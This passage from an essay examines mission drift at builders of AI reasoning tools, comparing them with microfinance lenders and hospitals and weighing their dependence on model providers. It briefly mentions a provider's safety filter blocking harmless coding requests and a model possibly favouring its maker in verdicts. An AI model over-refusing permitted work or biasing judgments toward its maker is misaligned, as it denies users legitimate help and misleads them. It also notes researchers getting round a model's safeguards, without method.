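Manifold told investors that new-user numbers and activity had begun rising after the shutdown, for the first time in months. Play-money trading continued, and *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* describes users inventing complex loans in mana and accidentally re-enacting the 2008 financial crash. That suggests an active community, but gives little evidence of whether anyone used the forecasts to make decisions.

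The letter also set out a new plan for income. Manifold, by then a team of three, would open a job board and run forecasting tournaments sponsored by technology and finance firms. Many of its active users already worked at firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the trading company Jane Street. Manifold would try to attract more people like them, because a wider search for users might "dilute" the community.

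Taking money from employers who want to hire good forecasters may threaten Manifold's public value more than the cash prizes did. These employers need honest records of who was right, so they have reason to pay for accuracy. But they have little reason to pay to serve users they wouldn't hire, such as pensioners or local officials, or to get those users' questions answered. Anyone could still trade in mana, but the plan directed the work of a very small staff toward users whom employers value. The sweepstakes product was also failing commercially, so ending it doesn't show that Manifold puts its mission first.

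### Patterns and exceptions

| Builder | Who paid | What changed | Reason | Free or public part | Signs of drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FutureHouse and Edison | Mainly Eric Schmidt, then investors in Edison | Charity spun out a company in 2025 | Donations should pay for basic research | Basic agents stay free; academics lost their monthly Kosmos allowance | Clear at Edison, fewer at FutureHouse |
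| Polis | Largely the founders at first; the nonprofit seeks donations and offers services | Company gave way to a nonprofit, 2018–2020 | Continue the open-source work and mission | Open code and a free public site | Few so far |
| Metaculus | Worked with foundations and public agencies | Became a PBC in 2022; announced open code in 2024 | Match the legal form to its public work | Public forecasts | Few, but the choice of subjects deserves a check |
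| FutureSearch | A grant for a benchmark, then investors | Added research agents to forecasting | Probably a larger market | Benchmark promised to the public; public results | In the product more than the customers |
| Manifold | A blog's grant and investors | Tried cash prizes, then turned to employers | Weak demand and stronger rivals | Play-money markets | A narrower target audience |

Nearly all these builders turn to businesses and governments when they look for revenue. Edison sells to drug companies, FutureSearch sells to firms with data to process, and Manifold planned to sell to employers. Venture capital can't be the whole explanation, because the nonprofit behind Polis has no investors and has still considered a product for governments. Institutions have money to spend, whether the seller is a nonprofit or a company. Investors do increase how much a company has to sell. Polis could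 probably survive on a few government contracts, while Edison would need hundreds of millions of dollars a year in sales.

Builders usually keep free access when their funding changes, but they often reserve the best new features for paying customers. Edison follows this pattern most closely, and Elicit similarly reserves some features for organisations. Polis has been an exception so far, because its public code is the product. Manifold is another, because it closed the commercial version of its markets and kept the free one.

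Ought and FutureHouse, the two nonprofit labs that succeeded with researchers, both created companies and gave scale as a reason. Polis also found users around the world, but it went from a company to a nonprofit. Their users may explain the difference. Drug companies would pay for Ought's Elicit and FutureHouse's tools and wanted them to work with private data, while the governments and activists who used Polis had reason to want code that anyone could inspect.

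Forecasting organizations seem to find it hard to support themselves by selling forecasts. Metaculus worked with foundations and public agencies, Manifold hoped to earn money from its forecasters' talent, and FutureSearch added cheaper research tasks. This fits Finnveden's guess that forecasting is useful but not useful enough to transform most professions, as well as the view that forecasts are public goods. FutureSearch is a partial exception because it charges for individual forecasts, though only 20 to 50 cents each.

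Most of the reasons in the table come from the organisations themselves, and they depend on the audience. Rodriques and White stressed that donations would go to basic research when writing to FutureHouse's supporters, while Manifold talked about profitability when writing to investors. Both accounts may be true, but a charity is unlikely to tell its donors that the founders wanted equity, or a company to tell its investors that it turned down a profitable contract.

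The sample also leaves out builders that failed early, which seldom publish a history, and builders that kept the same funding and users, which have no change to announce. If Polis had closed in 2015 with its code still private, few people would know about it now. Leaving out the failures makes every route look safer than it is, and leaving out the builders that didn't change makes drift look more common than it is. These five cases can therefore show how drift happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

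## What studies of mission drift in other fields found

Hundreds of microfinance lenders and American hospitals have come under commercial pressure, but fewer builders of reasoning tools have. The lenders and hospitals also keep records that researchers can compare.

### Microfinance

Microfinance institutions make small loans to people ordinary banks turn away. Many began as charities, and some have since become shareholder-owned banks. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in the field, warned that better-off clients crowd poorer ones out of any credit scheme.

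In *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) looked for drift in data on 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008. Their main sign of drift was a growing average loan, since poorer people generally borrow less. They found no such growth. Older lenders made smaller loans on average than younger ones, even though average income in developing countries nearly doubled over the period. Lending to groups and in rural areas increased, although lenders reported less of a preference for women, another group that microfinance set out to serve.

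The study also explains what could cause drift. Leaving aside savings deposits and the risk of default, a lender's profit on each borrower is its margin times the size of the loan, minus the cost of serving that borrower. Rearranging gives:

average loan = (profit per borrower + cost per borrower) ÷ margin

Suppose the margin is 20 percent and each borrower costs $60 a year to serve. The lender breaks even on a loan of $300. If it wants a profit of $20 per borrower, the average loan has to rise to $400. But if it cuts its costs to $40 per borrower, it can make the same profit on a loan of $300.

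Mersland and Strøm found that loans were larger where lenders had higher profits or higher costs per borrower, and that costs had the stronger effect (0.85 against 0.54 on a common scale). Larger loans are usually taken as a sign that borrowers are less poor. Commercial pressure can therefore move a lender away from poor people by making it seek more profit, but it can also move the lender toward them by reducing its costs.

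The main weakness is the sample, because lenders volunteered to be rated, mostly to attract outside money, and the ratings usually covered only four to six years. The comparison by age also mixes different lenders, so some could have drifted while new lenders with smaller loans kept the average down. *Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009), which used data on 600 lenders in 84 countries, did find signs of drift among lenders that were commercialising rapidly, whose average loans grew as their mix of clients changed. Both results could be right, because a flat industry average can hide drift among the lenders that are changing fastest. But the 2009 study's data came from 2007 alone, which makes it hard to follow any one lender over time.

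Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2007), in *Financial Performance and Outreach*, compared 124 leading microbanks in 49 countries. Some earned profits while serving poor people, but there was a trade-off between profitability and serving the *poorest*. Because the sample consisted of leading microbanks, the results are less informative about weaker ones. The same three economists later found, in *Banks and Microbanks* (2013), that microbanks pushed further into poorer markets in countries where ordinary banks reached more people. Profit-seeking lenders may turn to poor customers because other lenders already serve the richer ones.

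Loan size is an imperfect measure of mission drift. A loan may grow because the borrower's business did well, which is what the lender hoped for. A lender may also add richer clients and use the profit to subsidise poor ones. *On mission drift in microfinance institutions* (Armendáriz and Szafarz, 2011) distinguishes this cross-subsidy from drift, in which richer clients displace poor ones. Average loan size rises in both cases. If a lender with 900 loans of $100 adds 100 loans of $2,000, its average rises from $100 to $290, even though no poor client has lost a loan. Mersland and Strøm suggest two better measures, the share of clients below a poverty line and the average loan to new customers.

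### Hospitals that became for-profit

Most American hospitals are nonprofit or government-owned, and hundreds have changed owners since the 1990s. Herpfer, an economist who has studied them, told the Darden School of Business that people on either side of the argument could find data to confirm what they already believed.

The best-known reassuring study, by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014), compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that didn't. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* explains that the researchers matched hospitals by size, teaching status and region, then compared how each group changed. Margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 at the others. Death rates, standards of care, and the proportions of poor, disabled and minority patients did not change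 measurably. Jha said in the Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014) that focusing on profit status was "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve care.

The study followed hospitals for only two years after conversion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*. It also used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, so "poor patients" meant poor patients within Medicare. The researchers had no reliable measure of charity care and said they couldn't rule out a fall in it.

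Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, looked more closely at unprofitable care. They followed 5,064 hospitals from 1991 to 2019, of which 509 became for-profit. Hospitals usually convert after years of losses, so in a simple comparison, problems the new owners inherited could look like effects of conversion. The economists therefore used state laws that make conversion harder, for example by requiring the attorney general's approval. If these laws affect patient care only by changing whether hospitals convert, as the method assumes, any difference in care associated with the laws should come from conversion itself.

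Research on hospitals found that for-profit status reduced both spending on emergency rooms and the number of days of care for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Medicaid pays hospitals less than private insurers do. Hospitals that converted to for-profit status added beds for surgical intensive care, which is profitable, and cut other intensive-care beds. Nonprofit hospitals near them got more emergency visits. For-profit hospitals also invested more when health-care shares were doing well, while nonprofits invested more where the number of uninsured people was growing.

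The size of these effects is doubtful, though their direction is easier to believe. A rise of one standard deviation in the likelihood of being for-profit cut emergency spending by an estimated $55,000 per bed, which is more than the average of about $40,000. Herpfer and colleagues think the estimate reflects hospitals in serious financial trouble, whose decision to convert depended on the law. They also found that patients were less satisfied, but they had too little data to use the state laws for that result, so it may reflect other differences between hospitals that chose to convert and those that didn't.

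The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A hospital can treat as many poor Medicare patients as before while shrinking its emergency room and turning toward privately insured patients. Joynt and colleagues would record no change at that hospital, but Herpfer and colleagues would record a large one.

The evidence on deaths is also mixed. Studies of conversions in the 1990s generally found that death rates rose, but Herpfer and colleagues found no effect on local death rates in areas with a single hospital. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared 258 government hospitals that passed to private operators between 2000 and 2018 with public hospitals that did not change hands. The number of patients fell by 8.4 percent overall and by nearly 15 percent among those on Medicaid. Other local hospitals seem to have absorbed most of the patients not on Medicaid,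 but Medicaid admissions fell by 4 percent across the whole local market. A later revision added that deaths among elderly patients had risen. It estimated that the privatisations led to about 920 additional deaths a year and saved local governments $694 million a year. These hospitals had belonged to governments rather than charities, and the governments chose which to privatise, so the figures may not apply to a nonprofit that converts.

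Investors who want high returns may have a different effect from for-profit status alone. Sneha Kannan and colleagues compared 49 hospitals bought by private equity funds with 293 similar hospitals, according to HealthDay's *Drop in hospital salaries, staffing reported after private equity acquisitions* (2025). Medical Economics' *Study* reports that the acquired hospitals cut spending on salaries in emergency departments and intensive care by 16 to 18 percent, and that deaths of Medicare patients in their emergency departments rose by 13.4 percent. Deaths in intensive care did not differ significantly, but that result is harder to interpret because the acquired hospitals transferred more patients elsewhere, particularly sicker ones, as Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* notes. ESMT Berlin's *When private equity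 buys hospitals* (2025) concludes from its own evidence that the quality of care generally holds up, though patients' experience may suffer. Private equity funds usually buy established businesses and often cut costs, whereas venture investors pay for growth, so a start-up's users are less likely to suffer from early staff cuts.

### edX and SSRN

Harvard and MIT founded edX in 2012 as a nonprofit website where anyone could take university courses for free. In 2021 they sold it for $800 million to 2U, a publicly traded company that helped universities run online degrees. 2U promised to operate edX as a public benefit company and to keep a free way to take courses.

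Some of the limits on free learners came before the sale. In late 2018 edX, still a nonprofit, began reserving graded assignments for people who paid and put a time limit on free access to many courses. Like Ought's decision to build a product, this change can't be the result of a later takeover. Teaching millions of people for free was expensive, and edX needed income whoever owned it.

2U borrowed heavily to buy edX. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2024, and its lenders took over the company that September. Learners therefore depended on an owner whose debts were unrelated to the quality of the courses.

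The proceeds of the sale went to a nonprofit, now called Axim Collaborative, which supports the open-source software behind edX and pays for work on helping disadvantaged learners. Because Harvard and MIT had sold edX for cash, the nonprofit did not lose the money when 2U's bankruptcy wiped out 2U's shareholders. Ought, by contrast, holds shares in Elicit, which could become worth far more than any cash price it might have got in 2023, or nothing. Whether the edX sale was good for learners overall depends on what Axim achieves with the money, which is harder to measure than the number of free courses.

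SSRN is a website where scholars, mainly in the social sciences and law, post papers before journals publish them. Elsevier, a large commercial publisher of academic journals, bought it in 2016. SSRN had always belonged to a private company, though many scholars had treated it as common property, so the sale was not a conversion from nonprofit status.

Within weeks, several authors complained that SSRN had removed their papers over copyright. SSRN called the removals mistakes and said its policy hadn't changed. Posting and reading papers stayed free. That summer a group led by sociologists launched SocArXiv, a noncommercial alternative. Scholars could leave SSRN quite easily because they kept their papers and could post them elsewhere. An organisation with years of reviews saved in one company's evidence tool might find leaving harder.

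Free access also doesn't rule out drift at SSRN, because Elsevier can benefit without charging anyone. Elsevier sells journals and research software, so records of which papers scholars download are useful to it. A reasoning tool could similarly stay free while its owner uses people's questions to decide what to sell to their employers.

### Which findings apply to reasoning tools

The studies most consistently found that commercial pressure changes who gets served. Lenders that sought higher profits made larger loans, and private hospital operators treated fewer Medicaid patients. Evidence that commercial pressure lowers quality for the remaining customers is weaker, and studies of death rates disagreed. If reasoning tools followed a similar pattern, drug companies would get answers as accurate as before, while academics and small charities would lose access. Edison's cut to academics' free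 credits fits this pattern.

The finding about costs applies only in part to AI reasoning tools. As computing gets cheaper, a builder can serve each free user for less, much as an efficient lender can afford to make smaller loans. But a lender earns something on a small loan, while a free user pays nothing, so cheaper computing reduces the builder's loss without giving it a commercial reason to want that user. The builder might also spend the savings on longer, more thorough answers for paying customers.

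Other organisations may make up for some of the loss. When a hospital cuts back its emergency room, patients can go to another hospital, though Medicaid patients often seem to have gone without care. If a tool ends free access, students can use a general chatbot, so they lose only what the tool did better. That loss could be small for a simple literature search and large for a systematic review in which every figure links to its source.

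Comparisons before and after a change of ownership can mislead. Hospitals tend to convert when they are failing, so they may improve afterwards because of the new money rather than the new ownership. Ought and FutureHouse created companies when demand for their tools was growing fast, so later growth doesn't show that investors caused it. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* reports that nursing homes that changed from for-profit to nonprofit generally improved afterwards, but that they had already been improving before the change.

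### Why drift is harder to measure in reasoning tools

Researchers could study mission drift at lenders and hospitals because loans, patients and deaths can be counted, and many of these institutions report them in the same form. There is no agreed way to measure improvements in public reasoning, and the nearest substitutes leave out much of what donors care about.

| What researchers counted | Nearest equivalent for a reasoning tool | What the equivalent leaves out |
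| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loan size | Average revenue per user | Whether large customers joined the free users or replaced them |
| Days of care for Medicaid patients | Share of computing spent on people who pay nothing | Whether the tool helped them with questions that mattered |
| Deaths | Errors on questions with known answers | Open questions, and what people did with the answers |

A direct test would measure whether people decide better with the tool than without it. Suppose they make a good decision 50 percent of the time on their own and 55 percent of the time with the tool. A trial would need about 1,560 decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. To detect a fall in that benefit from five points to two and a half after a change of funding, researchers would need about 12,500 decisions in each of four groups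 (with and without the tool, and before and after the change), or 50,000 in total. Someone would also have to judge whether each decision was good without being misled by lucky outcomes.

Builders can publish their own scores much more cheaply, but those scores may be inflated, as may have happened in home health care. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* examined 429 agencies that send nurses and carers to patients' homes. All had changed owners between 2016 and 2019, 60 of them from nonprofit or government to for-profit ownership. After three years, the agencies' quality ratings had risen by almost half a star out of five. The agencies had reported improvements in measures such as how well patients could bathe, but their patients went to hospital as often as before. The study suggests that the agencies may have inflated their reports. There is a similar risk that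 Elicit's score on its own benchmark is inflated.

Access is easier to measure than reasoning. A funder could ask a builder to record how much computing non-paying users get, how far the free version lags behind the paid one, and how accurate the tool is on questions from fields that bring in no revenue. The record has to begin before the funding changes to provide a baseline. Outsiders could see how much Edison's academic users had lost because the company had published the old allowance.

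## What dependence on model providers does to a tool builder

When Edison cut academics' free runs, Rodriques said access to the new Kosmos depended on capacity. Most builders of AI reasoning tools rent much of their capacity from model providers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that sell access to frontier models. A charity needs these models as much as a start-up does, so a provider can put pressure even on a charity with no investors.

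### How one subscriber can become unprofitable

Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Suppose a subscriber pays $12 a month, the 2026 price of Elicit's Plus plan according to AI Agent Square, a directory of AI products. The subscriber has an agent research three questions that month. If each question takes a million tokens of input and the provider charges $4 per million, the builder owes the provider $12, the whole fee. The builder must also pay for the text the model writes and for its own staff.

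Prices differ between models. In June 2025 Google charged $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, a news digest from DeepLearning.AI. At those prices, reading would cost $3.75 for the three runs together, and writing would add $1.50 if each run wrote 50,000 tokens.

An agent can easily read a million tokens because, at each step, the model typically receives a record of everything the agent has done so far. If every step adds 5,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 5,000 tokens at the first step and 10,000 at the second. Over n steps, it reads a total of 5,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens.

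| Steps in one run | Tokens read | Cost at $4 per million | Cost at $1 per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 275,000 | $1.10 | $0.28 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | $4.20 | $1.05 |
| 40 | 4.1 million | $16.40 | $4.10 |
| 80 | 16.2 million | $64.80 | $16.20 |

If the token price falls by three-quarters, the agent can take only about twice as many steps for the same money, so cheaper tokens don't guarantee cheaper research. The table overstates the growth for many tools, since providers often discount text that a model has just read and builders can shorten the record as they go.

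Builders can save a lot when the task stays the same. In *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, a Latent Space podcast recorded before GPT-5 came out, Elicit's founders said one engineer had helped cut costs by 90%. Since then, Elicit has given its agent much bigger tasks, such as analysing gene sequences and microscope images.

A flat fee works if light users cover the cost of heavy ones. Suppose 100 subscribers pay $12 each, and each run of the agent costs the company $4. Ninety subscribers run it once and ten run it thirty times. The light users cost $360 and the heavy users $1,200, so the company loses $360. Without the ten heavy users, it would have $720 left over. The company therefore has good reason to limit use by the people who rely on the agent most, or to charge them more.

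Elicit began to change its usage limits on July 1, 2026. According to Elicit's *A more powerful Research Agent, with updated usage limits*, each subscriber now gets one monthly pool of usage that covers the agent, reports and systematic reviews, and more expensive plans have larger pools. Unused usage expires at the end of the month. Pro and Scale subscribers who run out can set a spending limit and buy more, and Elicit bills them each time they have used another $100. Subscribers on cheaper plans who run out can still search for papers but have to wait until the next month for anything else.

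Elicit says it moved to a pool because a quick answer and a long analysis are too different to count as one job each. It doesn't mention its bills from model providers, though many of the things that use up the pool would also raise those bills, such as long PDFs and a setting that has a heavier model read every paper. Elicit had once moved in the opposite direction, abolishing an earlier credit system and saying it wanted to make research "more unbounded". Other software firms have recently moved to pools too. UiPath, which sells office automation tools, replaced separate allowances for its AI products with a single monthly budget.

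The usage pool helps people with small questions. Under a previous plan for teams, Elicit allowed each user 20 reports or reviews a month, so a short report used as much of the allowance as a huge one. But more thorough work can use up the pool faster. Elicit advises people who want to save usage to turn off data extraction from figures, and screening full papers can use more than screening abstracts. A student close to the limit has a reason to choose the less careful option, while a drug company can pay for the better one. Elicit expects most users never to reach the limit, so the effect may be small.

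A nonprofit with a free tool has a different problem, because more use raises its costs without bringing in revenue. At $4 a run, a $100,000 grant would cover 25,000 runs if all of it went to runs. If the tool got twice as much use as expected, the money would last half as long, and the funder might not consider renewal for another year. Information technology made up more than a third of Ought's spending in the year to February 2023, when Elicit was still free.

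### Losing access to a model

In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI coding tool. Bloomberg had just reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave less than a week's notice. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned limited computing power. Windsurf also competed with Anthropic's own coding product, Claude Code. The planned takeover was the main reason Windsurf lost access, but OpenAI never completed it.

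In August 2026 OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor, another coding tool, two weeks after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI intended to stop supplying models on November 12 and would not provide new ones in the meantime. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. The market research firm IDC argues in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access to models into a means of competition and strengthened OpenAI's own coding product, Codex.

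OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the deadline when November 12 arrived and announced a new agreement on December 2 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). The tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, gained access to the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra model that OpenAI had planned to withhold. The agreement strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, and neither company disclosed the financial terms (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

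OpenAI has not said why it became more flexible. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats some of TechCrunch's guesses, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centre space to OpenAI. If those guesses are right, Cursor kept access to OpenAI's models partly because its owner had something to offer. A nonprofit with two employees, like the one behind Polis, would have much less to bargain with.

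Both disputes began with an actual or rumoured change of ownership. This is a particular risk for venture-backed companies, because their investors often need a sale. If the most likely buyer of a research tool competes with the tool's model provider, a sale could end the tool's access to its model.

Governments can also interrupt access to a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it, because Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned the model off for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Its older models kept working. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week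 government standoff*). A tool that relied only on Fable 5 would have been offline for almost three weeks, while one that could switch to an older model might only have given worse answers.

A provider can also change the conditions of use. Anthropic warned in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its new safety filter would block more harmless requests during routine coding. It also requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, and admits that this hurts it with customers. If a builder had promised a drug company that no supplier would store the company's documents, it couldn't use the model on them without breaking that promise.

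If a provider weakens a model without telling anyone, a builder may not notice that its reasoning tool's answers have become worse, and may keep advertising the old accuracy figures. Fortune (2026) reports that limits on what Fable 5 would do for AI research angered AI researchers, including some safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, complained that he had lost access in an "under the table fashion".

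Most lost access is more routine than this, because providers regularly retire old models. *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists several models that OpenAI planned to shut down on July 23, including two for searching the web. On June 11 OpenAI told developers that it would remove six more on December 11, including the August 2025 versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, according to Private DevOps. Programs that request them after that date will get an error. In November a developer on the OpenAI forum was still looking for a replacement for GPT-5 mini's ability to interpret images. OpenAI also retires whole products, and its *Deprecations* gives users of Agent Builder, a product for assembling agents, just under six months to move to something else.

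Six months is plenty of time to change a model's name in a program, but a reasoning tool also has to be tested again with the new model. A builder that knows how often GPT-5 mini misses a result in a clinical trial doesn't know how often its successor will. Users also can't rerun last year's review on the same model to see whether a different answer comes from new evidence or new software.

Grant funding is a poor fit for this upkeep. Guesstimate doesn't need a language model, so QURI can keep it running without full-time staff. If a two-year grant had paid for a tool built on GPT-5 mini when that model came out, someone would have had to rebuild and retest part of the tool after 16 months.

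### Providers as competitors

Model providers also sell their own research tools. Google launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes a report with citations, in December 2024. OpenAI released a product with the same name in February 2025. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude for Life Sciences for the kind of drug and biotechnology companies that Elicit also wants as customers.

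A builder that uses these companies' models is paying its competitors for every answer it sells. Suppose a provider's own computing costs are half its list price. A run that costs the builder $4 then costs the provider $2, so the provider can profit by charging $3, while the builder would lose money at that price. The provider can also include research in a general subscription people already have, which makes even a cheap separate tool look expensive.

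The specialist tool therefore has to be noticeably better. Elicit said in July 2026 that its paper search had beaten five other systems on BioASQ, a test that compares search results with the papers biomedical experts rely on. It also calls itself the most accurate AI product for scientific research. Both are a vendor's claims, as is its lead on BioDecisionBench. The search result is somewhat stronger evidence because Elicit didn't write BioASQ, but Elicit still ran the comparison. The result also measures only how well a system finds papers, and a system can find the right papers and draw the wrong conclusion from them. A fair independent test would use new questions, hide from the judges which tool wrote each answer, and be repeated every few months as the models change.

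A model provider might be able to copy what gave Elicit's agent its lead in BioDecisionBench. In early tests, the agent had no lead without its extra rounds of criticism and revision. If those rounds explain the lead, a provider could build similar ones into its own agent. Elicit's guidance on common reasoning errors might be harder to copy, but a provider has far more money than Elicit to spend on the attempt.

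Competition from model providers, like venture capital, pushes a company toward selling to large organisations. Students and casual users are the first to leave for a general chatbot, because a quick summary is often good enough for them. Those who stay are more likely to need the features that large organisations pay for, so a company could end up with the same customers as Elicit even if it had no investors.

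Nonprofits may feel this competition through their donors instead. Finnveden advises against building what industry will build anyway, so each new product from a provider gives donors a reason to stop funding something similar. Often they will be right to stop, since the public loses little if a cheap chatbot works as well. The danger is that a more convenient but less rigorous chatbot could take most of a nonprofit tool's users, and donors might mistake the decline for proof that nobody needed the tool.

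### Judging the company that supplies the model

Some reasoning tools should help people judge AI companies. A forecasting site might estimate the chance that a new model will cause a serious accident, and an evidence tool might check a company's safety claims. The builder of either tool may rely on the same company for the model the tool runs on, and perhaps for a grant or a contract. FutureSearch, for example, makes forecasts with AI and also sells research services to frontier laboratories.

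The model could be biased toward its maker. Elicit limited this risk on BioDecisionBench by using two other graders alongside Claude Opus 5. A builder could test for this bias by swapping the companies' names in a report and checking whether the model's verdict changes. The test is easy to run, though a model might recognise its maker's products from other details.

Commercial pressure is harder to test for. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't cut off Cursor and Windsurf for criticising them, so these cases show a provider's power over a tool, but not that it would use that power against a critic. A cautious builder might still drop a comparison that made its supplier look bad rather than risk losing access, and nobody outside would know the comparison had existed.

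AI companies are also becoming important donors. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Keosha Varela describes Claude Corps, a $150 million Anthropic programme that gives nonprofits trained staff, grants and AI tools. In June 2026, OpenAI's foundation committed $50 million to a fund that helps nonprofits and other public service organisations use AI. Most recipients will be charities that work in fields such as health and have no reason to assess AI models. Varela mainly worries about what happens to these charities' sensitive data and whether they can leave when the free tools end. She suggests that nonprofits decide in advance how they would switch.

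Credits for a company's models make a nonprofit more dependent on that company than a cash grant would. Suppose a provider gives a nonprofit $100,000 a year in credits. The nonprofit can't spend them on a rival's model, so it will probably design its tool around the provider's. If the credits end after two years, it has to find $100,000 a year, cut its service, or rebuild the tool for a cheaper model. With the same amount in cash, it could have chosen the cheaper model from the start.

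Varela also proposes that nonprofits ask AI companies for shares, to benefit from the industry's growth. This could give a food bank a more secure income, but it would be a bad arrangement for an organisation that evaluates AI companies, because a report that lowered a company's value would also lower the value of the evaluator's shares. Varela's other proposal, that AI companies subsidise permanent staff, would cause a milder version of this conflict of interest.

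A tool builder can accept donations from AI companies and still do honest work. EleutherAI, for example, has taken support from two of them and still serves its original aim. Having several funders makes it easier to do without any one of them. The risk is greatest when one company supplies the model, funds the builder and is also the subject of the tool's conclusions.

### Switching to another provider

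A builder can protect itself by using several providers. Cursor said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of its users' traffic, so losing access to them would have been a nuisance but probably not a disaster. Elicit also seems well prepared to switch models. Its founders told Latent Space that every couple of months they tested new models against the ones in use, on tasks such as summarising papers and answering questions about them. They used the tests to see whether a new model was better, but the same tests would also show what Elicit would lose by switching.

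Windsurf's experience shows the limits of this defence. It offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount and soon found other companies that could host the older Claude models, but it had no direct access to the new Claude 4. Users who wanted Claude 4 had to open their own account with Anthropic and connect it to Windsurf. OpenAI would have let Cursor's users do the same with its models. Programmers can manage that, but a local official checking a claim about school meals probably won't.

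Switching providers doesn't protect a tool builder from changes that affect all of them, such as a general rise in prices. It also doesn't help much with competition from providers if all the alternatives sell research agents too. And a small nonprofit may not be able to afford the testing needed to switch safely.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model frees a builder more completely from dependence on a provider, because the builder can download it and keep running it whatever the developer decides. No one can change that copy without the builder's knowledge, which also makes old results easier to reproduce.

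Elicit has long used open models for part of its work. In early 2023 it trained one to summarise abstracts briefly, without adding anything that wasn't in them. A few searches could require several hundred of these summaries, so they had to be cheap. At the time of the podcast, Elicit sent roughly as many queries to open models as to closed ones, but it spent more on closed models because it used them where no open model was capable enough. These proportions may have changed a great deal since then.

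The gap between open models and the best closed ones matters less for tasks that both can do well. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. But Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was no more dangerous than others, and finding known flaws is a narrow task. An open model could be just as good at deciding whether a paragraph mentions a placebo and much worse at planning a whole review. Ought's original method would have made it easier to switch to an open model because it divided research into small questions, whereas a builder that leaves more of the reasoning to one large model has a greater need for the best model available.

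Running a model also costs money. Suppose a server that can handle a large open model rents for $20 an hour. That comes to $14,400 over a 30-day month, as much as 3,600 agent runs at $4 each. A builder whose tool does fewer runs than that would spend less by staying with the provider. The builder could also pay a hosting company by the token to run the open model. The builder would then depend on the host, but many companies can host the same model, so the builder could switch hosts without changing the tool's answers much.

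### Data, workflows and selling to agents

Investors often ask what stops a model provider from copying a company's product. One common reply is proprietary data, but Elicit's main sources are not proprietary. According to an Oregon State University library guide, Elicit searches open repositories such as Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed, and trials on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov. Anyone can build on these sources, which benefits the public but makes Elicit easier to copy.

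The files and past reviews that customers store in Elicit are harder for a rival to obtain. They give the company some protection, but partly by making it harder for customers to leave. They also give Elicit another reason to prefer organisations with large private collections over individuals with one question.

Elicit's founders gave a different answer when they discussed GPT-5 before its release. They said research is such a large field that Elicit would still have plenty to do when a better model arrived. They may well be right, and a company can stay useful for a long time by moving to harder problems, but it has to keep finding ones that general models can't yet solve and that someone will pay for. Elicit's recent additions, such as gene-sequence analysis, are better suited to that strategy than to the needs of a school board.

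Elicit is also trying to sell to companies whose AI agents might replace it. On July 15, 2026, it introduced an API, which lets other companies' programs use its functions directly, and a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. A drug company's own agent, running on Claude or GPT, can now get evidence from Elicit and do the rest of the work itself. The drug company pays the model provider for the rest of the work, so a long run no longer has to reduce Elicit's margin.

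Letting AI agents use Elicit could bring careful evidence work to people who would never open Elicit themselves. It also gives the agent's developer control over what those people see. Elicit's own interface links claims to their sources, but an agent may pass on only a conclusion. If the developer later builds a search tool that seems good enough, it can stop using Elicit, and users may not notice that the evidence behind their answers has changed.

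## Which legal and ownership rules can hold a mission in place

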